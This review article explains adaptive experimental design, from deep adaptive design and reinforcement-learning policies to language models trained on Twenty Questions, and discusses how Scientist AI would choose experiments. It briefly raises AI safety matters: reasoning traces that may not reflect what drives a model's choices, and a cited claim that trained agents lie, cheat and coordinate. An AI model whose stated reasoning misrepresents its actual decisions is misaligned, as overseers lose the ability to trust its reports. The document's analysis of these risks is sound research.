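The third difference is exploration. The policy in deep adaptive design always returns the same design for the same history, and the gradient only indicates whether a slightly different design would be better. Training can get stuck at a design that is better than similar ones but worse than a very different one. Blau and colleagues train a policy that adds random variation to its designs and reduces it as performance improves, so it also tries designs far from the ones it is currently most likely to choose.

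### The main comparison

Blau and colleagues compared their policy with deep adaptive design and with step-by-step methods on three simulated tasks. The table gives lower and upper bounds on total information gain, in nats. For each task, the last column shows the step-by-step method with the highest lower bound.

| Task | Experiments | Reinforcement learning | Deep adaptive design | Step-by-step method |
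|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden sources | 30 | 11.73 to 12.36 | 10.97 to 12.38 | 7.77 to 7.80 |
| Baskets of goods | 10 | 13.97 to 17.79 | 10.77 to 13.37 | 9.55 to 24.40 |
| Predators and prey | 10 | 4.46 to 4.46 | Not applicable | 4.52 to 4.52 |

Reinforcement learning most clearly beats deep adaptive design on the baskets, where a simulated person rates on a sliding scale how much better one basket is than another. There, the lower bound on the information gathered by reinforcement learning is above the upper bound for deep adaptive design. For the hidden sources, the lower bound for reinforcement learning is 0.76 nats higher, but the upper bounds are almost the same. The ranges overlap, so the two policies might gather equal amounts of information.

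In the third task, the experimenter chooses a starting population of 1 to 300 prey animals and counts how many the predators eat in 24 hours. The experimenter uses these counts to estimate how often the predators attack and how long they take to handle their prey. Reinforcement learning did no better than the step-by-step method here, though it chose a design in 0.0015 seconds instead of 81. Blau and colleagues suggest that planning may help little in this task, or that the learned summary of the history may lose some information.

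The researchers attribute the result on the baskets to exploration. For many pairs of baskets, the simulated answer is at one end of the scale, where a small change in the baskets doesn't change the answer, so the gradient gives no direction. The policies from deep adaptive design proposed baskets from a narrow range near the middle of the design space, while those from reinforcement learning used all of it. When the researchers switched off the simulator's derivatives, deep adaptive design could not run, but reinforcement learning gave nearly identical results.

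The step-by-step rewards also helped. When Blau and colleagues gave the whole reward at the end instead, the lower bound fell from 11.73 to 9.79 nats for the sources and from 13.97 to 12.13 for the baskets. In the search for sources, this naive use of reinforcement learning had a smaller lower bound than deep adaptive design.

### Simulators without a likelihood

The reward in this formulation requires the probability of each outcome, so the method of Blau and colleagues needs the simulator's likelihood, though not its derivatives. An earlier method, from *Implicit Deep Adaptive Design* (Ivanova, Foster and colleagues, 2021), needs the derivatives but not the likelihood. Many scientific simulators don't provide a likelihood. An epidemic simulator, for example, may generate a random course of infections without providing a formula for how probable that course was.

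The method trains a second network alongside the policy, which takes a complete history and a value of θ and scores how well they match. This score replaces the log-likelihood in the contrastive comparison between the true θ and the alternatives. A perfect second network would reproduce the original bound. Any error in the network can only lower the bound, so it never overstates the information gained. Ivanova and colleagues also call this network a critic, but it does not predict future rewards, so the method is not reinforcement learning in the narrow sense. After training, the experimenter can also use the network to estimate the posterior.

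In the search for two sources with 10 measurements, the policy gained at least 7.75 nats, compared with 7.97 for deep adaptive design, which had access to the likelihood. Working without the likelihood therefore reduced the gain by only about 0.2 nats. The best fixed plan gained 5.55 nats. A step-by-step method gained 4.64 nats and took 2,256 seconds to make its decisions, while the trained policy took 0.017 seconds.

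Ivanova and colleagues also used a network that keeps track of the order of experiments, so the experiments no longer had to be independent. This let them train a policy to choose five times at which to count the infected people in a simulated epidemic, to estimate the rates of infection and recovery. The policy gained about 3.92 nats of information, compared with 3.75 for the best fixed plan and 2.67 for evenly spaced times. These figures are less certain than the others because estimating them also relied on a trained network.

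### Learning to infer and design together

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *ALINE*, train one network both to choose designs and to supply the estimate of θ that deep adaptive design lacks. One part estimates the posterior, q, from the results so far, and another part picks the next design from a list of candidates. The reward for an experiment is the improvement in the network's own estimate:

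reward_t = log q(θ₀ | first t results) − log q(θ₀ | first t − 1 results)

For example, if an outcome raises the estimated probability of the true hypothesis from 1/8 to 1/4, the reward is 1 bit. When the rewards are added, the intermediate terms cancel again, leaving only the estimates before the first experiment and after the last. If the network's posterior were exact, the average total reward would equal the total expected information gain. Otherwise, it falls short by the average distance between the true and estimated posteriors, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the objective is still a lower bound.

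This method uses a policy gradient. After each simulated series of experiments, training makes designs that led to high rewards more probable. The method needs neither derivatives from the simulator nor a critic that predicts future rewards. But the rewards are fairly uninformative while the network's posterior is still poor, so training starts with a warm-up phase in which the network learns only inference, using randomly chosen designs.

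In a search for one source with 30 measurements, Huang and colleagues obtained a lower bound of 8.91 nats, compared with 7.70 for the earlier reinforcement-learning method of Blau and colleagues and 7.33 for deep adaptive design. On the baskets, the bounds were 14.37, 14.60 and 10.77, in the same order. Training for the source task took 21 hours with the new method, 63 with the earlier one and 7 with deep adaptive design. The new method trains faster than the earlier one because its reward does not require likelihoods for many rivals.

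The user can also choose what the experiments should estimate without retraining the network. Huang and colleagues tested this on a simulated observer who responds to stimuli of varying intensity. To estimate the observer's threshold and how sharply responses change around it, the policy chose stimuli near the estimated threshold. To estimate how often the observer guesses or has a lapse of attention, it chose very easy stimuli, since a mistake on those is unlikely to reflect poor perception.

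Bracher and colleagues pursue the same aim by differentiating the error of their posterior network through the simulator, without a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Their lower bound is 9.62 nats for the single source and 14.85 nats for the baskets. Both are higher than the published scores of the reinforcement-learning methods in their comparison, and they conclude that reinforcement learning is "not strictly necessary".

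Blau and colleagues attributed deep adaptive design's weak performance on the baskets task to its lack of exploration, but Bracher and colleagues added no random designs when training for this task and still got a high score. Gradient training without random exploration can therefore do well here, given a different training loss and different networks.

Their objective differs slightly from the others, though, because training reduces the error after every experiment, not just the last. Information gained early counts more than information gained late, since it also lowers the error at every later step. To save computation, the gradient leaves out how a design's result changes the policy's later choices, but a design still gets credit for making later results easier to interpret.

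In another test, the policy of Bracher and colleagues had to reconstruct a picture of a handwritten digit after uncovering six small patches. It scored 0.97 on a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match, while a method that searches for the best patch at each step scored 0.83. Both scored less than 0.5 with randomly chosen patches, so most of the improvement came from choosing better patches rather than from better reconstruction.

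Hedman and colleagues compare design policies with offline model-based reinforcement learning, which also trains a policy before it is used. They note that design policies are trained from a model alone, without recorded data, and that training can usually follow the gradient of the objective directly. Both differences concern the training method. The rewards used by Blau and colleagues add up to the score that deep adaptive design already maximizes, so avoiding reinforcement-learning algorithms does not by itself change what a policy is trained to achieve.

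### Adapting during the experiment

The policies described so far in this section keep their weights fixed once training ends. Hedman and colleagues retrain theirs partway through the series of experiments. They split the total expected information gain into the information from the first τ experiments and the information expected from the rest, given the first τ results. After experiment τ, only the second part can still change.

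The computer therefore estimates the posterior from the actual results and uses it as a new prior. It then simulates many possible continuations and trains the policy to do well on those, so the actual results affect the policy only through the new prior.

For one source and 10 measurements, the original policy gained between 7.04 and 7.09 nats of information. Retraining it after the sixth measurement, with 2,500 weight updates, raised the lower bound to 7.76 nats. In the delayed-reward task, retraining after 10 of the 20 questions raised the lower bound from 4.78 to 6.71 nats. The figures for the retrained policies come from only 16 simulated series each, because every series needs its own retraining.

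Hedman and colleagues also drew the source positions from a different distribution than the one used in training. As the difference grew, the original policy's information gain fell to almost zero. The retrained policy also did worse but still gained some information. So retraining can partly correct for a bad prior, though the researchers did not design it to fix wrong models in general.

Another way to adapt is to keep the weights fixed and search ahead before each decision. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning*, do this for experiments with limits that the policy did not encounter in training. A sensor might be able to move only a short distance between measurements, for example, or the experimenter might have a fixed budget. The best choice then satisfies

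value(history) = max over allowed ξ of [EIG(ξ) + γ × average over y of value(history with ξ and y added)]

The value of a history is the most information that the remaining experiments can be expected to bring. The remaining budget and the position of the sensor also affect it, because they determine which designs are allowed. Calculating this exactly would mean considering every possible future, so the method builds a small tree instead:

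1. The trained policy proposes a design.
2. A second trained network estimates the posterior, and the computer uses it to imagine one or more outcomes for that design.
3. The policy proposes a follow-up design for each imagined outcome, and so on to a chosen depth.
4. An optimizer adjusts all the designs in the tree together, within the limits, to raise the expected information gain.
5. The experimenter carries out only the first design. After the actual outcome, the computer builds a new tree.

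Guo and colleagues tested this on the baskets with a budget of 100 for the total change in goods from one comparison to the next. Their system gained 7.03 nats of information when it looked one experiment beyond the next, and 5.26 without look-ahead. The fixed policies of Blau and colleagues and Huang and colleagues gained 4.93 and 4.46. The search took about 19 seconds, while the fixed policies took less than a tenth of a second.

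Looking further ahead was not always better. Looking three experiments past the next one gained only 6.36 nats. Guo and colleagues suggest that errors in the estimated posterior build up along the branches of the tree, so the search is limited by the accuracy of the network that simulates the outcomes.

A policy can also adapt through its inputs. The policy by Zhao and colleagues extends the network of Huang and colleagues and uses the same kind of reward. The user can enter data from earlier respondents and an expert's beliefs, given as a histogram for each unknown quantity. In a search for two sources with 20 measurements, an accurate histogram let the policy reach the final score of Huang and colleagues' network several measurements early. With a misleading histogram, it did about as well as that network.

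Most of this robustness comes from training on a mixture of good and bad background knowledge, and the filter that discards conflicting information adds little. With data from five unrelated respondents, leaving out the filter lowered the score by 0.17 nats. The method of Blau and colleagues, which used no background knowledge, scored 14.34 nats in the same comparison, higher than the new policy scored even when it had data from five similar respondents.

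### What happens when the policies are in use

A policy can account for later experiments without simulating them when it is used, because training has built the planning into its weights. The table shows which methods still update their weights or simulate future experiments after the real experiments begin.

| Method | Training | Weights during use | Simulates ahead during use |
|---|---|---|---|
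| Foster and colleagues | Mostly simulator gradients | Fixed | No |
| Ivanova and colleagues | Simulator gradients | Fixed | No |
| Blau and colleagues | Reinforcement learning with a critic | Fixed | No |
| Huang and colleagues | Policy gradient | Fixed | No |
| Bracher and colleagues | Simulator gradients | Fixed | No |
| Hedman and colleagues | Mostly simulator gradients | Retrained | Yes, to retrain the policy |
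| Guo and colleagues | Policy gradient | Fixed | Yes, to choose each design |
| Zhao and colleagues | Policy gradient | Fixed | No |

The main texts of the seven papers that followed deep adaptive design report no tests with real participants or instruments. Computer models simulated the answers to questions about delayed rewards and the comparisons between baskets of goods. The retraining "during the experiment" also used simulated results. The images of handwritten digits were real, but a program uncovered the patches.

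These papers are about methods, so they do not rule out practical uses elsewhere. *Sequential Experimental Design for X-Ray CT Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* is closer to an application on a specific instrument. It uses reinforcement learning to choose the angles of an X-ray scan one at a time, with the aim of making scans fast enough to inspect products on a production line.

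## What changes when the design policy is a language model?

The policies described so far are small networks, each trained for one kind of experiment. For example, the network that deep adaptive design trains for source finding outputs only the coordinates of a measurement. A language model can write questions in ordinary English, using information from its pretraining about animals, diseases and many other subjects.

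That knowledge does not make it good at choosing a series of questions. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (Auzina, Strüber and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Twenty Questions, where the player has 20 yes/no questions to identify a hidden word. DeepSeek-V3.2, a model with about 670 billion weights, won only 14% of the games. Researchers have tried two remedies. One calculates information gain while the model is in use, and the other uses information gain to train the model beforehand.

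### Calculating information gain at run time

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, leave the language model unchanged and put a greedy design procedure around it. Before each question, the procedure does the following:

1. The language model lists possible solutions, such as famous people. The program discards those that conflict with the answers so far and treats the rest as equally likely.
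2. The model proposes several questions.
3. For each question and each remaining candidate, the model gives the probability of every possible answer. The program uses these to calculate the expected information gain.
4. The program asks the question with the highest gain.

A question's gain is the uncertainty about its answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the solution were known. In an example from the paper, the hidden person is a man born in the 20th century. Asking whether he is European splits the candidates almost evenly, and the answer is clear for nearly all of them, so the gain is 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80 bits. Asking whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal gains only 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01 bits, because the answer would be almost as uncertain even if his identity were known.

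With OpenAI's GPT-4o, this procedure raised the success rate on animals from 45% to 93%. Across all the models and categories that Choudhury and colleagues tested, it improved on simply prompting the model by an average of 37.4 percentage points. Both the calculation and the filtering of candidates mattered. When GPT-4o chose among the proposed questions itself, it won 70% of the animal games. When the program kept the calculation but did not filter the model's candidates, the rate fell to 25%, because many candidates contradicted earlier answers.

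*CA-BED* (Arnould, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) adds planning. It builds a tree of possible conversations, with three candidate questions at each point, and asks whichever of the first three questions leads to the most information, assuming the best follow-up is always asked. DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate rose from 57.7% to 82.9% in Twenty Questions, and from 27.6% to 46.0% in a detective game with five suspects.

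Planning may not be the main reason for the first of these gains. An older tree-search method, which also looks ahead, won 60.4% of the Twenty Questions games when it eliminated a candidate after one conflicting answer, and 90.1% when Arnould and colleagues changed it to lower the candidate's probability instead. Their own method also needs a list of hypotheses before the conversation starts.

Run-time calculation has also worked on real biological data. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Igoe, Grand and colleagues used published results on questions such as whether a drug changes a gene's activity in a cancer cell line. They trained a model only to give accurate probabilities, then used those probabilities to calculate which experiment to look up next. This yielded about 2.5 times as much information per experiment as prompting the best frontier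 model to choose.

### Training on the model's own beliefs

Run-time methods repeat their calculations before every question. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) do this work during training instead, in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*. They score each question with Choudhury and colleagues' calculation, using the beliefs of the model being trained, and add a reward for guessing the solution quickly.

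This more than doubled the Twenty Questions success rate of a model with 7 billion weights. A model with 14 billion weights improved by only 4.2 points on animals and 1.8 on plants. The trained models played 25 to 36 times faster than the run-time method and beat it in two of four comparisons.

Auzina and colleagues instead reward a question for how much its answer raises the log-probability that the model gives to the true solution. Huang and colleagues used this form of reward for a small network, but Auzina and colleagues count decreases as zero, so the rewards no longer add up to the total gain. Training with this reward raised the share of games won by a model with 4 billion weights from 13% to 34%, compared with 24% after training without it.

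In both methods, the model supplies part of its own score, so each update to its weights can change both which questions it asks and how informative those questions appear. Deep adaptive design avoids this because its simulator stays the same while the policy changes.

### Training against a fixed model of the experiment

*Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* restores this separation. Anita Kriz and colleagues at Cambridge trained a small version of Google's open model Gemma 4 to play Twenty Questions, as follows:

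1. The researchers fix a list of 200 animals, all equally likely at the start. This list is the prior.
2. GPT-5, a larger model, estimates how probable "yes", "no" and "maybe" are for any question about any of the animals. These estimates are the likelihood.
3. From a partly played game, the policy writes a reasoning trace, which is a passage of text that works through the problem, and then a question. It does this eight times from the same starting point.
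4. The program works out how probable each animal is given the answers so far, then calculates the expected information gain of each question.
5. Training makes an attempt more probable if it scored above the group's average and less probable if it scored below.

The last step is group-relative policy optimization, a reinforcement-learning method that compares attempts with each other and so needs no critic. For example, in a group of four opening questions, one might split the animals in half and score 0.69 nats, one might be true of a sixth of them and score 0.45, and two might each name a single animal and score 0.03. The first two score above the average of 0.30, so training makes them more probable, along with the reasoning that preceded them.

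The score can also include the gains from later questions:

return = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + … + γ^(K−1) r_K

Here r₁ is the gain from the question under evaluation, K is the number of questions counted, and γ is the discount factor. With K = 1, the objective is greedy. Kriz and colleagues use K = 1 for their main results, which therefore show what a language model can learn from a greedy objective.

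Blau and colleagues' per-step reward depends on the outcome that occurs. Kriz and colleagues remove this element of luck by averaging the reward over all the animals and answers. The averaged reward led to a success rate of 43.3% on animals, compared with 34.0% for the reward based on actual answers, but it did worse on celebrities, with 17.3% against 23.3%.

### Results on Twenty Questions

The 43.3% is for animals that were never the answer in a training game, although they were on the list of 200 used for scoring. The policy gained an average of 0.33 nats of information per question, about half of what a perfectly even yes/no split would give. It also won 40.7% of games about plants, a category absent from its training. It won more games than the original model in all four categories (animals, plants, celebrities and countries).

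Writing a reasoning trace before each question lowered the untrained original model's success rate in every category. The policy trained without a trace won more often than the original model on celebrities and countries but less often on plants. Only the policy trained with its reasoning improved in all four categories.

Kriz and colleagues also tested the run-time method of Choudhury and colleagues on the same small model. It won fewer games than the trained policy in most categories and took 2,376 seconds per game, compared with 39 for the trained policy. Some of the trained policy's advantage may come from GPT-5, whose judgements shaped its training, while the run-time method relied on the small model's own probabilities.

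The researchers also tested a misleading prior. They trained one policy on 100 varied animals and another on 100 mammals, but told both that the category was animals. On a mixed set of new animals, the first won 41.3% of games and the second 16.7%. When every candidate is a mammal, asking "Is it a mammal?" yields no information, so training does not reward the question.

The mammal-trained policy did worse than the original model on non-mammals. On mammals, it did worse than the policy trained on varied animals. Training a language model on a narrow simulator can therefore make it worse at some questions than it was before, despite its broad knowledge.

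### Rewarding one step or several

Kriz and colleagues tested planning with a larger variant of the selector puzzle. A patient has one of 32 diseases and is in one of three contexts. There are 24 disease tests, eight for each context, and one more test that reveals the context but nothing about the disease. They trained a very small language model, without reasoning traces, once with K = 1 and once with K = 2. The table shows how often the test results identified the disease.

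| Tests run | Trained with K = 1 | Trained with K = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 21.9% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 30.2% | 75.0% |

The K = 2 policy learned to identify the context first, which lowered its performance slightly at the start and raised it later. Each setting had only one training run, but the difference is large and has the expected cause.

The benefit in Twenty Questions was much smaller. Over three questions, the K = 2 policy gained 0.012 nats per question more than the K = 1 policy, and the K = 3 policy gained 0.008 more. Planning ahead helps little if a player can always find a question that splits the candidates evenly.

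Real questions do not always split the candidates so neatly. In a simulation with questions from GPT-5, the early question with the best immediate gain was also the best over a longer stretch only 20% to 40% of the time. But choosing greedily did only modestly worse, leaving about 28 animals on average after two questions, compared with 26 when choosing the first question with the second in mind.

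### Does the skill transfer to other tasks?

Medi-Q tests clinical questioning, starting with partial information about a patient and a multiple-choice question. For this test, Kriz and colleagues trained a new policy on guessing games about diseases in dermatology, neurology and gastroenterology. They let the policy ask five questions, which GPT-5 answered as the patient, using a case record. A separate GPT-5 then chose an answer to the multiple-choice question.

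On 95 dermatology cases whose diagnoses were not on the dermatology training list, accuracy rose from 90.5% with the original model's questions to 94.7% with the trained policy's. On 92 cases from specialties outside the training, it rose from 84.8% to 90.2%. These gains are four and five extra correct diagnoses, so the accuracy figures alone are weak evidence. The average probability that GPT-5 assigned to the correct answer also rose, from 76.0% to 79.2% on the dermatology cases and from 72.8% to 78.1% on the others. The results suggest that the skill can carry over from a medical guessing game to a simulated consultation, but they do not test transfer from animals to medicine.

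Hartmann and colleagues tested transfer from everyday Twenty Questions to Medi-Q and found little. Accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6% for their smaller model and from 54.1% to 54.2% for the larger one. These rates are not comparable with those of Kriz and colleagues, because in the Hartmann study the trained model also had to make the diagnosis.

The strongest evidence for a general skill comes from Auzina and colleagues, who trained a 4-billion-parameter model only on Twenty Questions. In a murder mystery, it succeeded 28.5 percentage points more often than a model trained without the belief reward. In a customer-service task, where it had to find out what was wrong with a product, it succeeded 11.1 points more often.

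In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) found no such transfer. They trained a language model to imitate a program that calculates information gain on three tasks: decoding hidden logic circuits, recommending films and guessing a secret word. Imitation worked well within each task, and the success rate on circuits rose from 0% to 93%. But when they trained the model on two tasks and tested it on the third, it did no better than the untrained model, and in one case it did worse.

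One possible explanation is that imitation teaches a fixed procedure, while rewards let a model find strategies that work more widely. Another is that the tasks of Li and colleagues have less in common, since testing a circuit differs greatly from comparing films. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations, so although transfer occurs in some cases, it cannot be assumed in others.

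### Open-ended questions and readable reasoning

A small design network chooses from a range or list that its designers set, while a language model can produce any question that can be put into words. Nobody could list those questions in advance, so Kriz and colleagues needed GPT-5 to judge them. One simple argument that small networks are safe is that they can only choose designs. That argument is weaker for a language model because its range of outputs is so much broader. In these experiments, though, only the wording of the questions was open-ended. The software accepted one question per turn and returned one answer, so the results do not show how such a policy would behave if it could act in more ways.

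A language model can also write down its reasoning, but the text may not reflect what determines its choice. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, a 2026 paper on models that control robots, distinguishes a stricter standard, under which the written reasoning must be part of the cause of the action, from a weaker one, under which the two only have to be consistent. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that correct answers to school mathematics problems can accompany invalid reasoning.

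Kriz and colleagues reward a reasoning trace only for the information gained by the questions that follow it, so a trace can earn a high reward without accurately explaining why the policy asked those questions. Their results show that training the reasoning improves the questions, but not that readers can rely on the trace as an explanation.

Li and colleagues provide better evidence on this point, because their model learned to write out its beliefs in a form the researchers could check. In the word game, it correctly judged which words were still possible on more than 99% of turns. In about 2% of games, it dropped the secret word from its written list, then repeated the same guess until the game ended. This suggests that the written list guides the guesses, but editing the list and seeing whether the next guess changes would test this directly.

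## How would Scientist AI choose experiments?

The most detailed account of how Scientist AI would choose experiments is a short passage in the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues. It describes a network that proposes informative experiments for humans to carry out. The passage does not propose training a policy over a whole series of experiments, which is what deep adaptive design does.

### The 2025 proposal

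Bengio and colleagues describe research as a cycle. Scientists start with data and form several theories that could explain them. They then design an experiment that can tell the theories apart, and add its results to the data for the next round. In their proposal, Scientist AI supplies the posterior over theories, and a separate network, the experiment generator, uses it to propose experiments. Humans then carry out or simulate these experiments. Bengio and colleagues measure how good an experiment is by its expected information gain, with the theory in place of θ.

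There are too many possible experiments to score each one, so the generator would be a GFlowNet, a network trained to sample objects with probability proportional to a given reward. The paper says only that more informative experiments should be more likely to be sampled, so the reward could be any quantity that increases with information gain.

Calculating the information gain directly would mean simulating many combinations of theories and outcomes for every experiment. The paper therefore adds another network, the information-gain estimator, which predicts the gain from a description of the experiment. Each of its training examples comes from a simulation:

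1. An exploratory version of the current generator proposes an experiment.
2. Scientist AI samples a relevant theory from its posterior.
3. Scientist AI samples an outcome, assuming that the theory is true and that someone runs the experiment.

Scientist AI then gives two probabilities for this outcome, one assuming the sampled theory and one averaged over all theories. The estimator learns to predict the logarithm of their ratio:

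target = log [ p(outcome | theory, experiment) / p(outcome | experiment) ]

The target varies between simulations, even for the same experiment. If training minimizes squared error, the estimator's best prediction is the average target, which is the expected information gain.

In the earlier example, a drug works with probability 0.9 under one theory and 0.3 under an equally likely one, which averages to 0.6. The experiment is to give the drug to one patient. The table shows the four possible training examples.

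| Sampled theory | Outcome | How often | Target (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works with probability 0.9 | Works | 45% | 0.585 |
| Works with probability 0.9 | Fails | 5% | −2 |
| Works with probability 0.3 | Works | 15% | −1 |
| Works with probability 0.3 | Fails | 35% | 0.807 |

The weighted average is about 0.30 bits, so one patient provides a little under a third of the information needed to settle which theory is right.

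In ordinary Bayesian design, the denominator of this ratio is the hardest part to compute. Here, a single query to the Predictor would supply it, because the Predictor is already trained to average over theories.

Bengio and colleagues would also use Scientist AI as a guardrail to keep the generator from proposing dangerous or unethical experiments. This process is the basis for their claim about "obviating the need for reinforcement learning agents in scientific discovery".

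The paper reports no test of the generator or the estimator. Researchers have used GFlowNets to approximate posteriors over causal theories, but, according to the paper, only in particular domains and with theories short enough for a fairly small network to generate.

The paper's reasons for distinguishing Scientist AI from a reinforcement-learning agent also fit the Predictor better than the experiment generator. Bengio and colleagues point out that Scientist AI has no explicit reward and answers questions of any type, including questions unrelated to reaching a goal. The generator, however, has an explicit reward and only proposes actions. They also describe a GFlowNet as "a stochastic policy or generative model". The design avoids real-world trial and error because its rewards come from simulated experiments, but the same is true of deep adaptive design.

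### How the generator differs from a design policy

| | Experiment generator | Deep adaptive design policy |
|---|---|---|
| Training score | Information gain of an experiment | Total information gain of a series |
| Output | A random sample that favours informative experiments | The same design every time for a given history |
| Effect of new results | They change the posterior, so the generator needs more training | They enter the history, and the weights stay fixed |
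| Who runs the experiments | Humans | Not specified |
| Safety check | A guardrail on the proposed experiments | None |
| Evidence | None reported | Simulated experiments |

Sampling can be much less efficient than choosing the best experiment. Suppose one experiment would gain 1 bit of information and 99 others would gain 0.1 bits each. If the generator samples in proportion to information gain, it picks the best experiment only 9% of the time and gains 0.18 bits on average. If the reward is the fourth power of the gain, it picks the best experiment 99% of the time and gains 0.99 bits on average. Sharpening the reward this way is called lowering the temperature. Bengio and colleagues mention elsewhere in the paper that changing the temperature can turn a GFlowNet into an approximate optimizer, so a builder could make the generator behave almost like a maximizer.

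Sampling also has the advantage of giving scientists varied proposals, and if the guardrail rejects one, the generator can draw another. It also relies less on the estimator's top choice, whose value the estimator may have overestimated. But scientists who run several proposals at once may get redundant results. For example, two experiments that answer the same yes/no question might each provide 1 bit of information alone but only 1 bit together.

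The estimator needs more training because its only input is a description of the experiment, so its predictions are valid only for the posterior it was trained on. In the drug example, once results from several patients have made one theory much more probable, treating another patient yields less information, but the estimator's input for that experiment hasn't changed. A design policy takes the results as input, so it can respond to them without further training.

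The effects of the reward remain after the weights are fixed. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio explains that a system trained by reinforcement learning "keeps behaving as if rewards were still coming". Bengio is discussing large models, but the point also applies to the generator between updates and to a small design policy, which keeps choosing the designs that scored well in training.

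The laboratory, more than the network, determines who runs the experiments. People could carry out every design a policy chooses, or the laboratory could connect the generator to a robot. The 2025 paper suggests that narrow agents might be safe to operate if their limited abilities keep the risk of losing control small enough, and one of its examples is an agent that runs a robotic apparatus for drug discovery. Scientist AI could check such an agent's actions. A specialized design policy might therefore be acceptable under the 2025 proposal even if it counts as an agent.

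### How far ahead would the generator plan?

The 2025 paper does not specify whether the generator should consider later experiments. The most natural reading is that it is greedy, because its reward is the information gained from an experiment, after which the cycle restarts with new data. The paper also lists short planning horizons among the ways to make agents safer, since they limit an agent's ability to form complex and dangerous plans.

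But an "experiment" could also be a protocol with several steps. In the selector puzzle, reading the selector and then the bit it points to could count as one experiment. The generator would credit that experiment with the full bit of information, although the first step gains nothing by itself. Bengio and colleagues write that many variants of their process are possible, and nothing in their description excludes this one.

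This approach becomes impractical for longer series. With ten possible designs and yes/no outcomes, a protocol for five experiments has to specify a design for each of 31 possible histories (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16). There are 10³¹ such protocols, and each additional experiment roughly doubles the protocol's length. A design policy avoids writing out the protocol because it only has to compute a design for the history that actually occurs. Extending the generator to long series would probably result in something very similar to a design policy.

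### What changed in 2026

LawZero's 2026 overview describes Scientist AI as further removed from experiments. Fornasiere and colleagues write that it "neither performs experiments itself" nor desires new understanding beyond what it can deduce from past data. They add that users have no way to give it a drive to experiment.

The overview divides the system into a neutral estimator, which is the Predictor, and a generator. This generator has a different job from the experiment generator of 2025. It proposes hypotheses, explanations and questions, and the overview does not mention using it to choose experiments. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that it can generate ideas freely and need not meet the estimator's safety standard, because its proposals have no effect without the estimator's approval. The estimator's training must be myopic, meaning it rewards only an accurate answer to the current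 query. This rules out objectives based on expected future performance, such as those used in planning, and therefore any objective that covers a whole series of experiments. The overview does not address whether such an objective would be acceptable for a generator.

The 2026 technical paper discusses the objection that a competitive AI system would have to run experiments, gather information and adapt to what it finds. Bengio and colleagues reply that the whole system can do these things even if the Predictor does not. The agency can come from human processes or from scaffold code with explicit, audited criteria. The Predictor's training data stay fixed during each training run, but if researchers observe the consequences of its answers, they can add those observations to the data for a later run. Documents found by a tool can also become part of a query once the system has recorded who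 claimed what.

However, the paper's rules for tools are hard to apply to experiments. A tool may be used only if it reduces the approximation error on the current query, and success for any trained component that selects tools should mean improving the Predictor's training objective. This objective measures how far the Predictor's answers are from the correct posterior for the existing data. A calculation or simulation can bring the answers closer to that posterior, but a laboratory experiment adds data and so changes the posterior itself.

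Suppose the existing data support two theories equally. A Predictor that gives each a probability of 50% is already correct, so no experiment can improve its score on that question. An experiment could still provide a full bit of information. A policy trained to maximize information gain would therefore not satisfy the rule as written, although humans or audited code could choose the experiment.

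The 2026 papers do not withdraw the 2025 claim, and like the 2025 paper, they say that Scientist AI itself does not carry out experiments. But the 2025 paper outlined how to train a network to choose experiments, while the 2026 papers leave the choice to people or the scaffold, without specifying a method. The claim that science can do without reinforcement-learning agents therefore still rests on the untested 2025 proposal.

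Experiment design also does not seem to be LawZero's immediate priority. The organization still expects Scientist AI to contribute to scientific breakthroughs, but it will first serve as a guardrail for other AI systems. According to Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

### When is a whole-series policy worth having?

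A builder might want a design policy for its speed or for its ability to plan, but these advantages matter in different settings. Speed matters when experiments are quick, as in an adaptive survey or the electric-motor test. If each experiment takes a month, the builder has plenty of time to retrain a greedy generator before the next one.

Planning matters more when experiments are slow or expensive. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate solution takes almost no time or money, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. A laboratory that can afford only five tests wastes a fifth of its budget if it chooses the first one poorly.

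Planning also matters for preparatory steps such as calibrating an instrument. If a greedy generator's score counts only information about the theories, nothing in the score favors these steps. Scientists can add the ones they recognize as necessary, so a whole-series policy would be most useful for those they would otherwise miss.

In other cases, greedy design loses little or nothing. If each experiment measures an independent quantity, one result does not change the value of the others. The best plan is then to run the experiments with the highest individual gains, as greedy design does. Planning also adds little when a good next experiment is nearly always available, as in Twenty Questions.

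Long plans are also less valuable when the model is likely to change. A whole-series policy relies on its simulator staying adequate until the last experiment. The third result might suggest a theory that the simulator never included, which could make the plan for the remaining experiments useless. A greedy generator retrained after every round would at least choose each experiment using the latest theories.

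### Can a system learn causes without experimenting?

Critics of Scientist AI argue that observation alone cannot always reveal what causes what. If people who take a supplement are healthier, the supplement might improve their health, healthier people might be more likely to take it, or higher income might lead to both. An experiment that assigns the supplement at random can separate these explanations. On this view, a system that never intervenes in the world cannot be relied on to find the right causal model.

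One answer is that background assumptions can rule out some of the alternatives. Bengio and colleagues restrict the Predictor's causal models so that effects cannot come before their causes. The training data would also include the results of medical studies and other experiments that humans have run, so the Predictor could learn from interventions without making any. Bengio and colleagues accept that the data will not distinguish between some causal models. The Predictor may still learn causes despite the objection, but what it can learn depends on which experiments other people or systems have chosen.

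Another criticism is that Scientist AI becomes part of an agent as soon as people carry out the experiments it suggests. Defenders reply that the danger comes from outputs selected to bring about particular outcomes. An honest Predictor's answers depend on the evidence, whatever people intend to do with them. This defence does not cover an experiment generator or a design policy, because training selects their outputs for the information the experiments are expected to produce.

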